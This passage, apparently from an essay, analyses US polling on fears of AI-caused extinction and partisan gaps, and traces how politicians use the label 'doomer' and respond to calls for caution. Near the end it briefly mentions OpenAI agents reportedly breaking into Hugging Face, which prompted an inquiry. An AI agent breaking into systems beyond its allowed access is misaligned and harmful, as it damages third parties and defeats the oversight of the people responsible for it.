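Evidence on the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is thinner. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Three weeks of alarming news about extinction therefore had little effect on people's expectations of AI in ordinary life. The news may have affected fears of extinction more, but YouGov's published comparison for that question runs from 2023 to the autumn of 2026, so it can't separate the effect of the resignation from that of earlier events.

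The fall in concern from 46 to 36 per cent between April 2023 and late 2024 could be read as a backlash. People may have stopped believing the warnings after a year and a half in which nothing terrible happened, or they may have forgotten them as newspapers moved on to other subjects. But concern recovered before the book appeared, and Yudkowsky had not become any less certain.

### Belief, worry and priority

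People can think extinction possible without worrying about it, and can worry without wanting politicians to deal with it first, but pollsters often report all of these views as "fear". Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a *Politico* survey in which the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults, from 13 to 15 September 2026, to choose between levels of risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. The results range from about a quarter to about three quarters of respondents.

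| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | I am concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | I am concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

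Events may explain some of this spread, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "likely to go extinct".

Many of these opinions are also loosely held. In the Yahoo poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. These figures add up to 114, so at least 14 per cent of respondents must have said both. The two answers are compatible, because a machine less intelligent than humans could start a war, but they are far from the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is about superhuman AI. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

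In the *Politico* poll, 17 per cent of respondents said that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity. If they meant it, near-certainty is more common among the American public than among AI researchers, since the published averages imply that at most about 14 per cent of researchers are near-certain. Most of these respondents probably meant something vaguer than a p(doom) of 90 per cent. Even so, a claim that about one in six Americans will endorse in a poll can't seem absurd to the whole public.

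Worry about extinction has evidently had little effect on what voters want politicians to do first. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely and 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. About 2 per cent did both, since 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, about the same share as among everyone else, though rounding makes this calculation rough.

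One reading is that people don't really believe what they tell pollsters. Jain himself thinks the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where the polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. In a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

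### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about AI in the summer of 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey in which 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. An American study by Clearer Thinking from October 2025 still found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

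Since 2023, a gap has opened between liberals and conservatives, at least on some questions. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by the autumn of 2026. Earlier in 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned.

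The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The next table adds two surveys to the *Politico* poll and YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives. They are YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

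| Autumn 2026 | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% |
| Companies should pause development | 58% | 44% |
| I am concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

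The same share of each party is nearly certain of AI doom. The parties differ most on how serious the risks are and how fast AI should develop, which are closer to current policy. This suggests that party loyalty has shaped views on AI more through arguments about regulation and Trump than through estimates of the chance of doom. Two thirds of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, and liberals may have come to distrust a technology that he and several billionaires promote. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken in the week after Coxon resigned, reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship. Most people in that survey wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

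The figures fit two explanations for why conservatives did not become as worried as liberals did. Republican officials' ridicule of "doomers" may have discouraged them from worrying, or they may have trusted a Republican president to handle the matter. Either could be true without any influence from Yudkowsky, though he could have made the ridicule easier.

### How much damage the polls could miss

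Americans' concern about extinction from AI was about the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, and by the autumn it had risen by 19 points among liberals. This makes it unlikely that Americans have come to regard everyone who warns of extinction as a crank, because concern should then have fallen.

A smaller loss is not. Suppose that 30 per cent of Americans have heard that AI will certainly kill everyone, and that the claim put off one in ten of them who would otherwise have worried. Concern would then be lower than it might have been by

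0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03,

or three points, which is about eight million adults. No poll of 1,100 people could detect a loss of that size, even if pollsters had a second America to compare with. They couldn't detect a gain of three points either.

YouGov's total went from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 45 per cent in April 2026, although AI became far more capable in that time. Someone who thinks that people nearly certain of doom have done harm could argue that concern would have grown without them, perhaps to 60 per cent. But Pew's question about daily life, which has nothing to do with extinction, has been just as flat since 2023, so something more general than distaste for Yudkowsky is probably keeping both results steady.

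Polls of the public also can't show a loss among the few thousand officials, legislators and journalists whose opinions matter most for policy. The evidence about them is what they have said and done.

### What politicians mean by "doomer"

David Sacks, who served as the White House's AI tsar, has used the word "doomer" more prominently than any other American official. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no leading model had improved itself into a godlike superintelligence and left the others behind. This is an argument against a fast takeoff, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects. It weakens a moderate estimate of the risk only if that estimate also assumes a fast takeoff. Two months later Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, published an essay calling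 himself both an optimist and afraid. Neither Clark nor Dario Amodei, whose estimate was 25 per cent, had claimed near-certainty. By then Sacks had also used "doomer cult" to describe people who worried about jobs.

Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a phrase that applies to people who put the chance of AI doom at 1 per cent as well as those who put it at 99. In January 2026 Jensen Huang complained that "very well-respected people" had painted a "doomer narrative", and questioned the motives of chief executives who ask governments for regulation. He was criticising moderates in his own industry, as he did again in September.

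The AI industry has mostly spent its political money on arguments other than ridicule of AI doom. Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, back Leading the Future, a political committee set up in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The law covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least a hundred people, or cost a billion dollars, and doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration police. Whoever ran them evidently thought that voters in a Democratic district would object more to his work at Palantir than to his concern about AI risk.

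Other critics of people worried about AI have linked them to China. Around the start of October 2026, Shapira discussed the week's AI politics with the writer Robert Wright, who had published an essay accusing the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders, the physicist Max Tegmark and David Krueger as China's stooges. The charge was the same for all three, although Tegmark puts the probability of AI doom above 90 per cent, Krueger puts it above 50, and Sanders is not known for stating an estimate.

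Trump also cited competition with China. He rejected Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, saying America should lead the race, and he has opposed a slowdown for fear of losing the advantage. Axios reported that in mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a view that applies equally whether the risk is 10 per cent or 99 per cent.

Near-certainty was therefore seldom the target. In politics, "doomer" is a label for people who want rules on AI, and opponents also apply it to critics of job losses and to chief executives. Yudkowsky may still have helped make the word sound fanatical. If so, calling a cautious official a doomer does more damage than it would without books like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the public record isn't enough to tell how much more.

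### Politicians who listened

Some politicians have consulted people who are nearly certain of AI doom. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, held a private forum on doomsday risks and invited the head of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Three months after his speech in Paris, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, whose lead author puts the risk at 70 to 80 per cent, and he didn't mock it.

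In 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, began working together on AI rules and proposed licences for powerful models. On 29 September 2025, they introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing, including for loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had appeared two weeks before, but the timing is probably a coincidence given the senators' earlier proposal. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

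Sanders went furthest, proposing a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Such a ban was the core of what Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME, though the bill did not include the airstrikes he had proposed. On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders said there that a handful of the richest people in the world were making almost all the decisions about AI, with virtually no say for the public. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland cited the fears of people who build AI and wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Hinton has also briefed members of Congress. A coalition from Sanders to Bannon would be hard to build if both sides found the subject ridiculous.

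The most consequential call for caution came from a moderate, Amodei, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators inside the AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down. Their support gave the idea more weight in Washington than Yudkowsky could have, but in Quinnipiac's poll 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none at all. Distrust of these executives, who now voice moderate estimates of the risk most loudly, may hurt the credibility of those estimates more than anything Yudkowsky has said.

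Trump responded on 29 September by hosting executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, where they signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. Nvidia signed, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the chance of doom at zero a few weeks before.

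Wright thought Trump was mostly "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train", and pointed out that the companies had agreed to police themselves but the government had not agreed to police them. He suspected that a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which became public the next day, would mainly let Republican candidates say before the midterm elections that they were dealing with AI. Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

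Shapira credited this change to Coxon's resignation, while Wright credited it mostly to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. If Wright is correct, the politicians were responding to events and to voters who had read about them, and would probably have done much the same whether the best-known doomer had put the odds of doom at 99 per cent or 20.
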